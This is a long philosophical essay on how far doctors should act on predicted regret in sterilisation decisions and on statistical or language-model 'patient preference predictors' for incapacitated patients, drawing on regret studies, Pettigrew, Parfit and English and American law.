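Marta's doctor is probably thinking of the US Collaborative Review of Sterilization, which enrolled 11,232 women who were sterilised at ages 18 to 44 between 1978 and 1987. Researchers interviewed them for up to 14 years afterwards. In *Poststerilization regret*, Hillis, Marchbanks and colleagues (1999) estimated that 20.3 per cent of women sterilised at 30 or younger would say in at least one follow-up interview that they regretted it, against 5.9 per cent of women sterilised later. A woman who said at 33 that she regretted it but was content again at 40 still counts towards the 20.3 per cent.

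Longer follow-up finds much more regret. *Regret after decision to have a tubal sterilization* (1985), which reported early results from the same project, found regret rates among 5,022 women of only 2.0 per cent after one year and 2.7 per cent after two.

More recent figures come from the National Survey of Family Growth, which asks American women about the operation once instead of following them over time. Danvers and Evans (2022), in *Risk of Sterilization Regret and Age*, used the answers of 1,549 women from 2015 to 2019. They counted a woman as regretting the operation only if she had undergone a reversal or definitely wanted one. By this measure, 12.6 per cent of women sterilised between the ages of 21 and 30 regretted it, compared with 6.7 per cent of those sterilised later.

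*Desire for reversal after tubal sterilization in the United States, 2006–2023* (Chiang, Gariepy and colleagues, 2026) uses data from the same survey up to 2023. In the latest round, which had complete answers from 391 women, 21.3 per cent definitely or probably wanted a reversal and 13.5 per cent definitely did. The public data for that round omit age at sterilisation. But among 3,344 women in earlier rounds, the odds of wanting a reversal were about twice as high for those sterilised at 30 or younger as for those sterilised later, after adjusting for factors such as income and number of children.

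One in five is therefore a fair rough figure for women of Marta's age, but it depends on what women are asked and when. In the 1982 round of the survey, 26 per cent of sterilised women wanted more children but only 10 per cent wanted a reversal, according to GLOWM's *Sterilization*. Danvers and Evans found that older women were less likely to report regret. They compared different women rather than following the same women over time, so their finding doesn't show that regret fades. If it does fade, the doctor needs to explain why he sides with Marta at 38 rather than at 48.

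The evidence on childless women conflicts. Among women sterilised at 30 or younger, Hillis and colleagues found the least regret in those with no children, at 6.3 per cent. Chiang and colleagues found that childless women were much more likely than mothers to want a reversal, but their 2006–2019 sample included only roughly 30 childless women, fewer than one in a hundred. I would put more weight on the 6.3 per cent, though it may also be too low because doctors were turning most young childless women away, so those who got the operation were probably unusually determined.

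The same problem affects a 2022 survey of 400 American adults without biological children, described in Healio's *Few adults without biological children regret decision for permanent contraception* (2024). Of those who had had a procedure, 99 per cent strongly agreed that it was the right decision. But the researchers recruited people through Reddit, TikTok and Facebook, and 47 per cent had been turned down by several doctors before one agreed. If doctors stopped refusing, less determined people would have the procedure and the rate of regret might rise.

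### Four women overruled for each regret

If doctors refused the operation to 100 women like Marta, they would prevent about 20 regrets and overrule about 80 women who would not have regretted it. Among young childless women, whose regret rate is 6.3 per cent, they would overrule about 15 such women for each regret they prevented.

The survey that Danvers and Evans used allows a similar calculation for an age limit. Of every 100 women surveyed who had the operation, 58 had it between the ages of 21 and 30. About 7 of those 58 regretted it, as did about 3 of the other 42. Refusing everyone under 31 would have prevented about 7 of the 10 regrets, but it would also have meant overruling about 51 women who did not regret the operation.

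The doctor can answer that one regret may be much worse than one refusal, so we shouldn't just compare the number of women harmed. Refusing everyone harms 80 women and operating on everyone harms 20, so refusing does less harm overall only if a regret is more than four times as bad as a refusal. He has some grounds for thinking it is, because Marta could use a coil for a few years and ask again, whereas a woman who wants a baby after the operation may never have one.

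But asking again helps only if someone eventually agrees. Leah Spasova, a psychologist from Oxfordshire, spent ten years enquiring about sterilisation before her local health authority turned down her request for funding. Refusal can also have much worse effects than inconvenience, such as an unwanted pregnancy or years of side effects from another method. None of these studies followed women after a refusal to see how many came to resent it, so we know the rate of regret only for women who had the operation. The calculation also leaves out what the 20 gain from the operation before they regret it, which may be ten years without worrying about pregnancy.

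### What the guidance tells doctors

The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG) tells its members not to set thresholds for sterilisation based on a woman's age or number of children. Guideline Central's *Permanent Contraception* lists this among the college's official recommendations, along with counselling to reduce regret. The full statement, ACOG's *Permanent Contraception* (2024), advises doctors to discuss youth and relationship difficulties as risk factors for regret, and to side with the patient when in doubt. The college accepts that refusing people may reduce regret, but thinks taking the decision away from them is the greater wrong. It borrows the phrase "dignity of risk" for what patients would lose if refused.

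British practice is less uniform. *Female sterilisation*, an NHS referral guideline for York and Scarborough, strongly discourages referring women under 30 because so many of them regret the procedure. PHSO's *Women refused sterilisation because they might regret it* (2026) reports that the health ombudsman sided with Spasova, whose health authority cited regret as a reason to refuse women but routinely paid for vasectomies. The ombudsman found this unfair and noted that clinical guidance, which isn't mandatory, recommends counselling about regret instead of a blanket exclusion. Most of this criticism concerns inconsistency, and that part would not apply to an authority that also cited regret to refuse men.

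A consistent policy would also treat patients differently by race and income. After adjusting for age, income and other factors, Chiang and colleagues found that the odds of wanting a reversal between 2006 and 2019 were 1.73 times as high for Black women as for white women. The odds for women in the highest income group were less than half those for women below the poverty line. A doctor who refuses Marta because women like her often regret the operation should, by the same reasoning, refuse Black women more readily than white women and poor women more readily than rich ones. Hardly any doctor would defend that, especially in a country whose public programmes once sterilised poor women and women from ethnic minorities against their will.

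He could say that age is different because everybody is young once, so an age limit treats people equally over a whole life. That is a reasonable point about fairness between people, but Marta would still go without the operation from 28 to 31, when she may need it most.

### Mistakes and changed lives

The 20 women who regret the operation do so for different reasons, and the surveys don't separate them. Marta might have thought a surgeon could simply undo it. Chiang and colleagues cite a study in which 34 per cent of people who had read the US government's consent form for sterilisation still wrongly believed the operation was reversible. Or Marta might have mistaken the exhaustion of having a newborn for a settled wish to have no more children. In both cases she would later regret the operation because of a mistake she was already making at 28.

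Suppose Marta makes neither mistake. At 34 her marriage ends, and at 37 she meets a man she would love to have a child with. Women whose relationship ended after the operation, or who began a new one, report more regret. But Marta was right at 28 that she wanted no more children with her husband, and she may have been right about the odds of leaving him. Her decision could still have been a good one, just as it can be sensible to turn down a bet that would have won.

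She could also have been wrong about the odds. According to the Guttmacher Institute, women whose relationship involved substantial conflict before the operation were more likely to regret it, so a new partner can sometimes be foreseen. Marta's doctor can ask her whether she wants no more children at all or just none with her current husband. If she hasn't thought about it, the question may change her mind at 28. If she has, she has already considered the possibility of a new partner in making her decision.

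A woman can regret sterilisation even though her preferences haven't changed. ACOG points out that a woman who asks for a reversal may have had the operation under pressure, or because she couldn't get a reversible method of contraception. If Marta's husband is pushing her into it, she may already want another child. In that case the doctor would be right to refuse her because of what she wants now, and wouldn't need to predict regret.

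These distinctions matter because counselling can prevent some kinds of regret without overruling anyone. If 5 of the 20 thought the operation was reversible, telling them the truth would prevent their regret, and the 80 could still have the operation. Waiting might help too. In the study by Hillis and colleagues, regret among the younger women was 22.3 per cent when the youngest child was under a year old, but 11.3 per cent when the child was between four and seven. Some of that fall may come from selection, because women who still want the operation after several years are surer of it, but a delay would still help to identify them. ACOG nevertheless regards the operation as time-sensitive, partly because some patients have insurance only during pregnancy and shortly after the birth.

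### Being glad of a refusal

Marta's doctor may tell her that she will thank him one day. Suppose he refuses to sterilise her, she becomes pregnant by accident, and at 38 she adores her third child and is glad that he refused. Her gladness would not show that he was right to refuse, for the reason Elizabeth Harman gives in her argument about the pregnant fourteen-year-old, discussed in the first section.

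In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) gives a version of Harman's example in which the answer is especially clear. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about 40. If she waits three months, the virus and the risk will be gone, but she will have a different child. She knows that if she conceives now, she will love that child and prefer having had it to having had any other. Almost everyone thinks she should wait.

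As with the fourteen-year-old, her later preference would be reasonable, but it would come from a love she doesn't yet have when she decides.

Similarly, Marta's gladness about her third child shows that she loves the child, which we could have predicted whether or not refusing to sterilise her was wise. A doctor who receives grateful letters from mothers he refused to sterilise therefore learns very little from them about whether he should have refused.

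Regret after the operation is better evidence, because no particular child exists for the woman to be attached to. If Marta finds at 38 that she wants a baby, she may learn something about herself that she could have wanted to know at 28. But contentment after the operation is weaker evidence than Marta might hope. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Aneri, expects to value conformity more if she joins the police, since people's values tend to shift to suit their jobs. Sterilised women may likewise come to value a life without more children partly because that is the life they have. If so, some of the 80 who never regret the operation are content partly because they have adapted to it, and their contentment doesn't prove that they chose well.

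Predicted regret sometimes can't guide a choice because the person would regret either option. In Pettigrew's example, Cheragh wants to write a novel, but writing it would raise her literary standards so much that she would wish she hadn't. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had. A woman who would regret either being sterilised or having a third child is in the same position, and telling her about only one of these regrets would mislead her.

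### The nobleman who didn't trust his older self

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit described a man who, unlike Marta's doctor, sides with the present self against the later one. A young Russian nobleman will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he later asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are so important to who he is that, if he loses them, she should think of the man who remains as somebody else.

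In middle age he does ask her to revoke it. Parfit suggests that she may reasonably feel bound to the young man she made the promise to, and that her middle-aged husband can't release her from it.

A lawyer who thought like Marta's doctor would have refused to draw up the nobleman's document, because he was young and would probably regret it. Most people find the nobleman more admirable than this refusal would suggest. He predicts that his values will change and treats that as a reason to protect his present ones. Pettigrew gives a more modest case, in which Fernando can irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension to charity, knowing that when he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children.

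The nobleman may be too confident, however. Suppose that by 50 he has watched the peasants on a neighbouring estate receive land with no tools or seed and lose it to a moneylender within two years. He has then learnt something, which he wouldn't have done by merely acquiring a taste for champagne, but his wife has promised to refuse him in either case. He could have asked her to refuse unless he could point to a fact that he hadn't known at 25 and that would have moved him then. It would be difficult for her to judge what would have moved him, but she knew him well.

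### When to defer to a later self

Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule for deferring to one's later beliefs in a 1984 article, "Belief and the Will". A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. According to his reflection principle, a person's credence in a claim A, supposing that her later credence in A will be *r*, should now be *r*:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r.

Here P₀ stands for her credences now and P₁ for her credences later. Suppose Marta will get a test result tomorrow. She thinks it will leave her either 90 per cent or 50 per cent sure that a lump is harmless, with an even chance of each. The principle implies that she should be 70 per cent sure today.

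This works when the later self has learnt something. If Marta will respond correctly to the result, she will end up as confident as she already thinks that result would justify. So if she knew only that she was going to be 90 per cent sure the lump was harmless, she could infer that the result justifies being 90 per cent sure, and she should be 90 per cent sure straight away.

The argument fails if something other than evidence changes Marta's mind. Someone who knows that a drug will make her certain she can fly shouldn't believe now that she can, and someone who expects to be drunk at midnight shouldn't trust the opinion she will have then of her driving. The argument also fails if Marta forgets evidence she has now. In a year she may be unsure what she had for lunch today, but that is no reason for her to be unsure now.

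Van Fraassen also argued that a clever bettor could guarantee a loss for anyone who breaks the principle, even without knowing more than that person does. David Christensen replied that a bettor could do the same to a husband and wife whose opinions differ, and they are not irrational for disagreeing. That seems right to me. The guaranteed loss shows that two sets of opinions conflict, but someone who expects to be drunk ought to disagree with the opinions she will have then.

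The analogue for values is that the value a person gives an option X, supposing that she will later value it at *u*, should now be *u*:

U₀(X | U₁(X) = u) = u.

Suppose Marta values the operation at 80, on a scale where staying fertile is worth 0. A forecaster tells her there is an 80 per cent chance she will go on valuing it at 80 and a 20 per cent chance she will come to value it at −40. If she defers completely, she should now value it at 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × (−40) = 56, so she should still have the operation. Complete deference would favour staying fertile only if her value for the operation in the unlucky case were below −320. So even if the analogue is right, a one-in-five chance of regret supports the doctor's position much less than he supposes.

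The analogue is most plausible when Marta's later self will have learnt something relevant. If the 20 per cent is the chance that she will discover how much she enjoys older children, she should lower her present valuation, because that discovery would bear on her decision. She has no such reason if it is the chance that her mother-in-law will wear her down over ten years. She can still count the misery of regret against the operation, whatever causes it, as she would a predicted headache, but she needn't treat the regret as an expert opinion on whether she should have more children.

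A new partner is a harder case, because neither ignorance nor manipulation explains the change. At 38, Marta would be valuing the operation in a different life. At 28, she can ask what she wants for that life if it comes about. She may decide that she would want to be able to have a child, or that three years of changing nappies were enough, whoever the father is. Her answer could reasonably differ from her preference at 38, for the same reason that Deborah's does.

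Someone who thinks that there is one correct set of values can reply that preferences, like beliefs, can be right or wrong about a fact, so later values can be evidence of it. Pettigrew considers a similar solution but finds the objectivism it needs implausibly strong. Even if that objectivism were true, it would not justify the unrestricted rule, because the nobleman could believe that there are facts about justice and still expect wealth to make him worse at recognising them.

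### Averaging over a lifetime

Pettigrew has a personal interest in the problem. He had spent over a decade trying to decide whether to adopt a child, knowing that he might come to value time with the child more than time with his friends. He proposes that a person should give some weight to the values of all her selves, past, present and future, and choose the option with the highest weighted average. If w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights, which add up to 1, the value of an option is

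U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + w₃U₃.

Economists call these values utilities, which are numbers that stand for how much someone wants each outcome. Suppose that the nobleman's utilities at three ages are as follows, including those of a boy who hoped to run the estate like his father:

| | Boy of 12 | Socialist of 25 | Landowner of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the land away | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| Keep the land | 50 | 0 | 80 |

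If the nobleman gives the boy a weight of 0.1, the socialist 0.6 and the landowner 0.3, giving the land away scores 1 + 60 + 0 = 61 and keeping it scores 5 + 0 + 24 = 29, so he should sign the document. If he swaps the socialist's and the landowner's weights, giving the land away scores 31 and keeping it scores 53, so he should not sign.

These figures assume that he will certainly lose his ideals. Suppose instead that he has an even chance of keeping them and still valuing giving the land away at 100 and keeping it at 0. His expected utilities at age 50 are then 50 for giving it away and 40 for keeping it. Even with a weight of 0.6 on his older self, he should now sign, by 61 to 29. With those weights, he should keep the land only if the chance of losing his ideals is above about 80 per cent. In Pettigrew's method, a forecast therefore supplies the probability of each future self but does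 not make that self an authority.

The method also explains why the choice feels hard, while siding with one self doesn't. But somebody has to set the weights, and in the example the answer depends on them. The socialist and the landowner would each give himself nearly all the weight. Pettigrew spends the second half of his book on how to set the weights, and a separate chapter on whether we can compare utilities between selves. The landowner's 80 has to measure the same amount of caring as an 80 would for the socialist, and it isn't obvious what would make that true.

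The nobleman would probably object, more basically, that his older self will be corrupt and so shouldn't get a share of the decision. A judge who expects someone to bribe her next week shouldn't average today's verdict with the one she will be paid to prefer. Pettigrew could give a corrupt later self a weight of zero, but he would need something other than a weighted average to tell which later selves are corrupt and which have learnt something.

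### Whether future reasons count now

Giving a future self any weight assumes that its reasons matter today. Shemmer tests this assumption with a young, careless hiker who jumps between rocks at the edge of a cliff without a rope. The hiker says he couldn't care less that a fall might leave him in a wheelchair for the rest of his life, cursing his younger self.

Under Sobel's principle, the hiker has a reason to be careful now because he will have one later. Sobel defends the principle by saying that following it serves a person's own concerns. Shemmer objects that this defence is circular, since the question is whether the hiker's future concerns should count today.

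If future concerns count because they belong to the same person, past ones should count too. But a man who once wanted a ditch to protect his house from floods has no reason to dig it after a hurricane has destroyed the house. Sobel could exclude such past concerns by counting only desires about the moment one has them. That would exclude a childhood wish to grow up to be a fireman, but also this afternoon's wish to go dancing tonight.

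Shemmer thinks that future reasons sometimes count now and sometimes don't, and that this can vary from person to person. People often misjudge what they care about. The hiker may care about his future more than he realises, and if so, he should adopt a policy of taking it seriously even on days when he feels indifferent. A subjectivist can accept this view because it makes the authority of future reasons depend on the hiker's present concerns, properly understood.

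A drawback of this view is that it gives no general answer. If Marta says she doesn't care at all what she will want at 38, she may be making the hiker's mistake. If she has imagined wanting a baby with someone new, and still thinks this possibility shouldn't determine how she lives for the ten years before it, she may have no reason to give it more weight. The doctor can't tell which is true from the records of 11,232 other women, but he can ask Marta, which he couldn't do if she were unconscious.

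## Predicting the treatment an incapacitated patient would choose

In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) describe a patient, S, who is 26 and married. Her heart stopped at home, and lack of oxygen severely damaged her brain before an ambulance crew revived her. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no advance directive, a document in which people record the treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. Her husband and her parents strongly disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

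In most American states, S's relatives would have to follow substituted judgement, the rule that they should choose what she would have chosen. To do this, they would have to predict her choice. In 2014 two bioethicists, Annette Rid and David Wendler, proposed that a statistical model could help.

### From a survey to a percentage

Rid and Wendler's patient preference predictor starts with a large survey. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, they wanted people to report their health, values, relevant experiences, and details such as age, education and religion, and to say which treatments they would want in various imagined medical situations. A computer would identify which characteristics go with which choices. When a patient like S arrived, her doctors would enter what they knew about her and her condition, and the computer would estimate how likely she was to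 want each treatment.

Sharadin (2018), in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, imagines doctors who have to choose between two treatments for an incapacitated man. At first they know nothing about him and can only guess. Then they learn that he is 34 and unmarried and has a degree, and that 90 per cent of such men prefer the first treatment, 8 per cent prefer the second and 2 per cent don't mind. They can now be 90 per cent confident that he prefers the first. Sharadin leaves open how confident they must be before they act. A bare majority may be enough when the treatments are medically equal and there is no other evidence, but it seems too little when one option is to let the man die.

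Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, had already described three ways of using such a prediction. In the mildest, relatives still decide but know what similar patients would want. In the most radical, the prediction replaces the relatives. The third lets people choose between these two in their advance directives.

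Earp and colleagues, who include Rid and Wendler, also want to use information about S herself. Their personalised predictor starts with a large language model, a program that has learnt to produce text by training on an enormous amount of writing. Engineers would train it further on S's emails, social media posts and medical records, and on any answers she once gave to questions about her values. If there were too little of this material, her family could answer questions about her. The model would then predict which treatment she would want, how she would want others to make the decision, and how strongly she would feel about each. It might predict that S would want the feeding to continue even though most young women like her would not.

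*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* presents a dilemma for this proposal, nicknamed *P4*, which S's case illustrates. If S once emailed a friend that she would never want to live on a feeding tube, her husband can read the email himself. If she wrote only about work and holidays, it is hard to see how a model could learn her views on feeding tubes. But her ten years of messages may contain many small clues, and a computer can go through them faster than her husband can. Only testing can show whether such clues are enough to predict what she would choose.

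### How often relatives guess right

The case for a predictor depends on how well relatives can predict a patient's choices without one. Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). They found 16 studies in which patients imagined being unable to decide for themselves, such as in a coma after a major stroke, and said whether they would want a particular treatment. Separately, a relative or another person who might have to decide for them guessed their answers. A year later, Shalowitz and colleagues reported that the studies covered 151 situations and 2,595 pairs of patients and guessers, and that the guesses were right about 68 per cent of the time.

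People chosen by patients to decide for them guessed the patients' wishes no better than next of kin did, and discussing those wishes beforehand did not make the guesses more accurate. Several studies found that doctors guessed even less accurately than relatives.

Earp and colleagues' description of relatives' accuracy as hovering around chance seems too harsh, since a coin would be right only half the time on a yes-or-no question. Relatives may well do worse than 68 per cent, though, when there is no clear medical reason to prefer one option. Relatives are also overconfident. In *I Wish I Knew*, a study of 667 Swiss people aged 50 or over, more than 80 per cent thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well, but the share who identified a given wish correctly ranged from 35 to 81 per cent.

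Patients aren't perfectly consistent either. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which roughly 30 per cent of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. Even if S had told her husband exactly what she wanted and he had remembered it, her preferences might have changed before she collapsed.

### Testing the predictors

Shalowitz and colleagues also used opinion polls to build a predictor with a single rule. In one national survey, 75 per cent of 1,311 adults would not have wanted doctors to keep them alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule was that a patient would want life-saving treatment if it gave her at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. Where a scenario gave no odds, the researchers went by whether it described the outlook as positive or negative.

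Although this rule took no account of who the patient was, it did as well as relatives on the scenarios from the review to which it applied. It matched the patient's stated choice in 78.5 per cent of cases, and relatives did so in 78.4 per cent. Both figures are well above 68 per cent, probably because these scenarios were easier than the rest.

Two methods with the same overall accuracy can still differ greatly in which patients they get wrong. Suppose that 75 of 100 patients would refuse treatment in a permanent coma and 25 would want it. A rule that always predicts refusal is right about the 75 and wrong about the 25. Relatives might be right about 60 of the 75 and 15 of the 25, which is also 75 in total. Relatives would therefore serve a patient who wanted treatment much better than the rule would. The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences, since doctors can stop a treatment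 the patient would have refused but can't reverse a death that treatment would have prevented.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) presents the first predictor to use machine learning, which finds patterns in data instead of following a rule that somebody wrote. Using data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older people, the researchers built three models to predict whether each person would prefer resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic details, another used information that hospital records are likely to contain, and a third used richer information about the person's preferences. The researchers repeatedly trained the models on four-fifths of the participants and tested them on the rest. All three models predicted the participants' preferences more accurately than their partners did, and the best average accuracy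 was 70.6 per cent.

That result is more impressive the more evenly the participants were divided. If 65 per cent of them wanted resuscitation, a model could score 65 per cent by predicting "yes" for everyone.

Tests of language models are at an earlier stage. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* used 50 simulated patients, based on the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each made 48 choices between two treatments, which differed in expected survival, the chance of living a long time, limits on health, and cost. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, had to predict choices it had not seen. Simulated patients may well be more predictable than real ones. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues put the accuracy of earlier work with language models at about 70 per cent, but only for average choices where patients' preferences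 were alike. They considered it unclear whether the models could predict the choices of individuals who differ, which is what S's family would need. Newer models may do better.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues had still not completed a prototype of their own when they wrote *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026). They point to a study in which a language model, personalised with interviews, predicted a wide range of people's attitudes and preferences with about 85 per cent accuracy, which they describe as close to people's own consistency over two weeks. But they accept that experiments are needed to find out whether the same is possible for medical decisions.

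None of these studies could compare a prediction with what an unconscious patient wanted. S can't confirm a prediction now, and if she dies she never will. If she recovered, her illness might have changed her, so what she said then would be weak evidence of what she would have said before. Earp and colleagues suggest studying people who are about to lose capacity and comparing predictions with what they want shortly beforehand. That would be better than asking healthy volunteers to imagine a coma. Until someone does this, the accuracy figures mostly measure how well a relative or a model can guess people's answers to hypothetical questions.

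### Substituted judgement and best interests

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* explains that substituted judgement has two parts. The first is the factual question of what the patient would have decided in her present circumstances if she had been able to decide. The second is the moral claim that this is the right decision to make for her. A forecast can help answer the factual question, but it can't help establish the moral claim.

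The factual question already allows for some reflection. Normally, a patient who can decide hears from a doctor what a treatment involves and how likely it is to work, and has time to think it over. S's family therefore has to predict what she would choose after an ordinary conversation with a doctor, which may differ from what she once said about a character in a film. They don't have to predict what she would want if she were perfectly consistent and had read every study of brain injury.

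English law instead requires anyone who decides for an incapacitated adult to act in her best interests, under section 4 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005. He must find out, as far as he reasonably can, her past and present wishes and feelings, especially any she wrote down while she had capacity. He must also consider the beliefs and values that would be likely to influence her decision if she could make it, and anything else she would be likely to take into account. He must consult the people who care for her where this is practicable and appropriate.

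The words "likely to influence" require a prediction of her reasons as well as her choice, so a figure of 80 per cent would be of limited use on its own. The Act doesn't require her beliefs to be justified. If S believed that God forbids anyone to withdraw food from the dying, her doctors would have to take that belief into account without deciding whether God exists. But the belief would not settle the matter, because they must weigh it against everything else that affects her interests. The final judgement is their own, and it is different from both predicting what she would choose and reconstructing her ideal reflection.

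Section 4 also forbids anyone to decide what is best for a person merely on the basis of her age or appearance. Doctors who predicted S's wishes from her age alone, and then followed the prediction without considering anything else, would break that rule. They might still break it if they also used her sex and postcode to make the prediction.

### Evidence about other people

American courts are wary of statistics, and the same wariness may apply to S. Sharadin describes a well-known puzzle in which a blue bus hits Jane's car. The Blue Bus Company runs 99 per cent of the blue buses in her city, and the Red Bus Company runs the rest. A somewhat reliable witness says that this bus belonged to the Red Bus Company. Jane only has to show that her claim against the Blue Bus Company is more likely true than false, and the figures seem more than enough for that. Yet most American courts would not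 find for her without some evidence about this particular bus, even if the company ran 999 in every 1,000 blue buses.

Sharadin then imagines a patient whose advance directive refuses palliative care in exactly her present condition. Her doctors provide it anyway, because 99.94 per cent of people like her would want it. Nobody has proposed using a predictor in this way, but Sharadin asks what the patient could complain about. She can't complain that she is less likely to get what she wants. People are sometimes wrong about their own preferences, so a forecast with a high enough percentage is more reliable than the directive. She also can't complain that the doctors ignored the directive if she wrote it only to get the treatment she prefers. Sharadin still suspects she has a complaint. He concludes that if courts are right to distrust bare statistics, doctors have the same reason to do so.

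One explanation is that a directive is a decision, while a preference is only something a decision might express. A pollster who was 99.94 per cent sure that a voter had ticked the wrong box would still have no right to change her ballot. This accounts for the complaint of the patient with the directive, but it doesn't give S one, because she made no decision that anyone could override.

A court also has a neutral outcome that a hospital lacks. When the evidence about the bus isn't good enough, Jane loses and the company keeps its money. If S's doctors reject the statistics, they must still either continue the feeding or stop it, with less evidence about what she wanted.

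In *Messy autonomy*, John (2018) shares Sharadin's unease. Earp and colleagues report a strong version of his view, on which a decision for S should draw only on the reasons, values and evidence that she took into account or would have. She would hardly have decided by looking up what other married women of 26 prefer. This is a good point about how S would decide, but her doctors, like someone watching Sartre's gambler, are trying to find out what another person would choose. Evidence can help them do that even if it would not have been a reason for her.

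Earp and colleagues reply that we don't hold relatives to John's standard. Suppose S told her husband that she would refuse tube feeding but didn't say why. He can report her answer without understanding it, and few people would say he had failed to respect her. Earp and colleagues think the same reasoning defends their own predictor, which draws on facts about S. But if people who write short emails tend to refuse treatment, the model might use the length of S's emails to predict her choice. This evidence would come from her own writing, yet she would find it no more relevant than her age.

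Whether a predictor respects autonomy also depends on what autonomy is. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, distinguishes sovereignty, which requires the patient to decide for herself, from authenticity, which requires the decision to fit her preferences. Neither a predictor nor S's husband can give her sovereignty. If authenticity is what matters, a more accurate prediction is an improvement, at least for patients whose preferences are typical of people like them.

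### Wanting a person to decide

Some patients may care about how others decide for them as well as what they decide. The philosopher Jakob Mainz argues that many people have strong preferences about how their preferences are predicted. S might hate the idea of a hospital treating her as a typical woman of 26, or of a computer reading her old posts. If the hospital predicts her choice in order to respect her wishes, it would be odd to ignore her wishes about the method.

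Earp and colleagues agree that people should be able to refuse a predictor, or to stop it from using certain sources, such as posts from more than ten years ago. That works for anyone who thought about it in advance, but S did not. They also hope the model could infer how she would have wanted others to decide. But if she would object to a computer predicting her wishes, she would presumably also object to its predicting that objection. For patients who never gave consent, they list several options without choosing between them, including asking relatives, using only public information, going ahead anyway and not using the predictor at all.

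Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler give the best-known defence of the original predictor, arguing that objections based on autonomy are no good reason to reject it. They consider two reasons for leaving decisions to the family. The first is that relatives have their own claim over the patient's treatment, but accepting this would radically change the practice in many countries of putting the patient's wishes first. The second is that patients want their families involved, in which case the hospital can show S's husband and parents the prediction and let them decide.

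Most patients may not insist even on that. Earp and colleagues cite figures from Jardas and his co-authors in which only 21.8 per cent of patients still put family involvement first after learning that relatives often don't know what a patient wants. Some patients might be more forgiving of their relatives, and answer differently, if they also knew that the Swiss models were wrong about three times in ten.

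*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for someone else. Of these, 21 supported the idea of a predictor, but a common view was that relatives should determine how treatment decisions are made. The other five would not use one, because they chose what was best for the patient rather than what she would have chosen. Some people worried that predictors might be biased against minority groups or used to deny expensive care.

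Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler think that predictors would help most when there is nobody else to consult. A patient with no family can't have her family decide, even if she would have wanted that. But nobody who knows her can challenge the model either. Sharadin (2019) discusses a patient in this position in *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions*. Somebody has to decide which facts about her the model may use and how much weight to give each, and several models may be equally reasonable. If one gives a 60 per cent chance that she would want treatment and another gives 45 per cent, her doctors face a version of Lonnie's problem with advisers who disagree.

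### A refusal based on a mistake

A predictor that learns from people's choices will copy their mistakes. Suppose that Ruth, who is 67, has severe pneumonia and is too confused to decide. Her doctors want to put her on a ventilator, a machine that would breathe for her while she recovers, and they think this would give her a 70 per cent chance of going home. The predictor gives an 80 per cent chance that she would refuse, because 80 of the 100 most similar people in its survey did. But her sister remembers that Ruth always said she would refuse because she thought hardly anyone comes off a ventilator alive.

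If Ruth's doctors follow the plain forecast, they won't ventilate her. A personalised predictor could make them more confident in that forecast, since its training data would include her messages to her sister.

Removing contradictions and unjustified beliefs might not help Ruth any more than it helped Lonnie. If she got the idea that she would never come off the machine from a hospital drama, it is unclear what she would choose without it. If she got it from a doctor who was out of date, her belief is justified and she still refuses. A fully informed adviser would know the true odds and, if that belief was her only objection, would want her to go on the machine.

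A better survey could give the same answer without an imaginary adviser. Suppose 50 of the 80 people who refused did so for Ruth's reason, and 40 of those 50 change their minds when interviewers tell them the true odds. If nobody else changes, 60 of the 100 now accept the ventilator. The best forecast for Ruth is based on the 50 who shared her reason, so there is an 80 per cent chance that she would accept.

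Both legal standards support ventilating Ruth. Substituted judgement depends on what she would decide if she could, and her doctors would have told her the odds first. For the same reason, under the English Act, her mistake would be unlikely to influence her decision. Her remark to her sister isn't a binding advance refusal, because in England a refusal of life-sustaining treatment must be in writing, signed and witnessed.

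Telling survey participants the facts won't correct every distortion. Earp and colleagues mention insurance status as one detail a predictor might use. Suppose uninsured people refuse intensive care more often because they don't want to leave their families with the bill. The predictor will assign uninsured patients a higher probability of refusing. If a charity has agreed to pay for one of these patients, she no longer has that reason to refuse, but her predicted probability stays the same. Without such help, the prediction may be right, but she would refuse only because she is poor. If a hospital saved money by following such predictions, it would confirm relatives' suspicions about its motives.

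### When a patient can no longer reflect

Despite these problems, prediction is easier to justify for S than for Marta, who could reflect and decide for herself. S can't, so if her doctors refuse to forecast her choice, either her husband or the doctors will decide according to their own values.

The doctors also have a different aim from someone who wonders what to value. They want to treat S as she would have wanted, whether or not she was right to want it. A good forecast that she would have wanted feeding to stop can give them a reason to stop it, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to think that a life like hers isn't worth living.

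What a patient would choose can differ from what she would choose if her beliefs were corrected, most clearly when her values seem mistaken. Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions because they believe God forbids them. An atheist doctor treating an unconscious Witness might think this belief is unjustified and that she would accept blood if it were corrected. Most people think he should still withhold the blood, as he would have to if she were awake and refused it.

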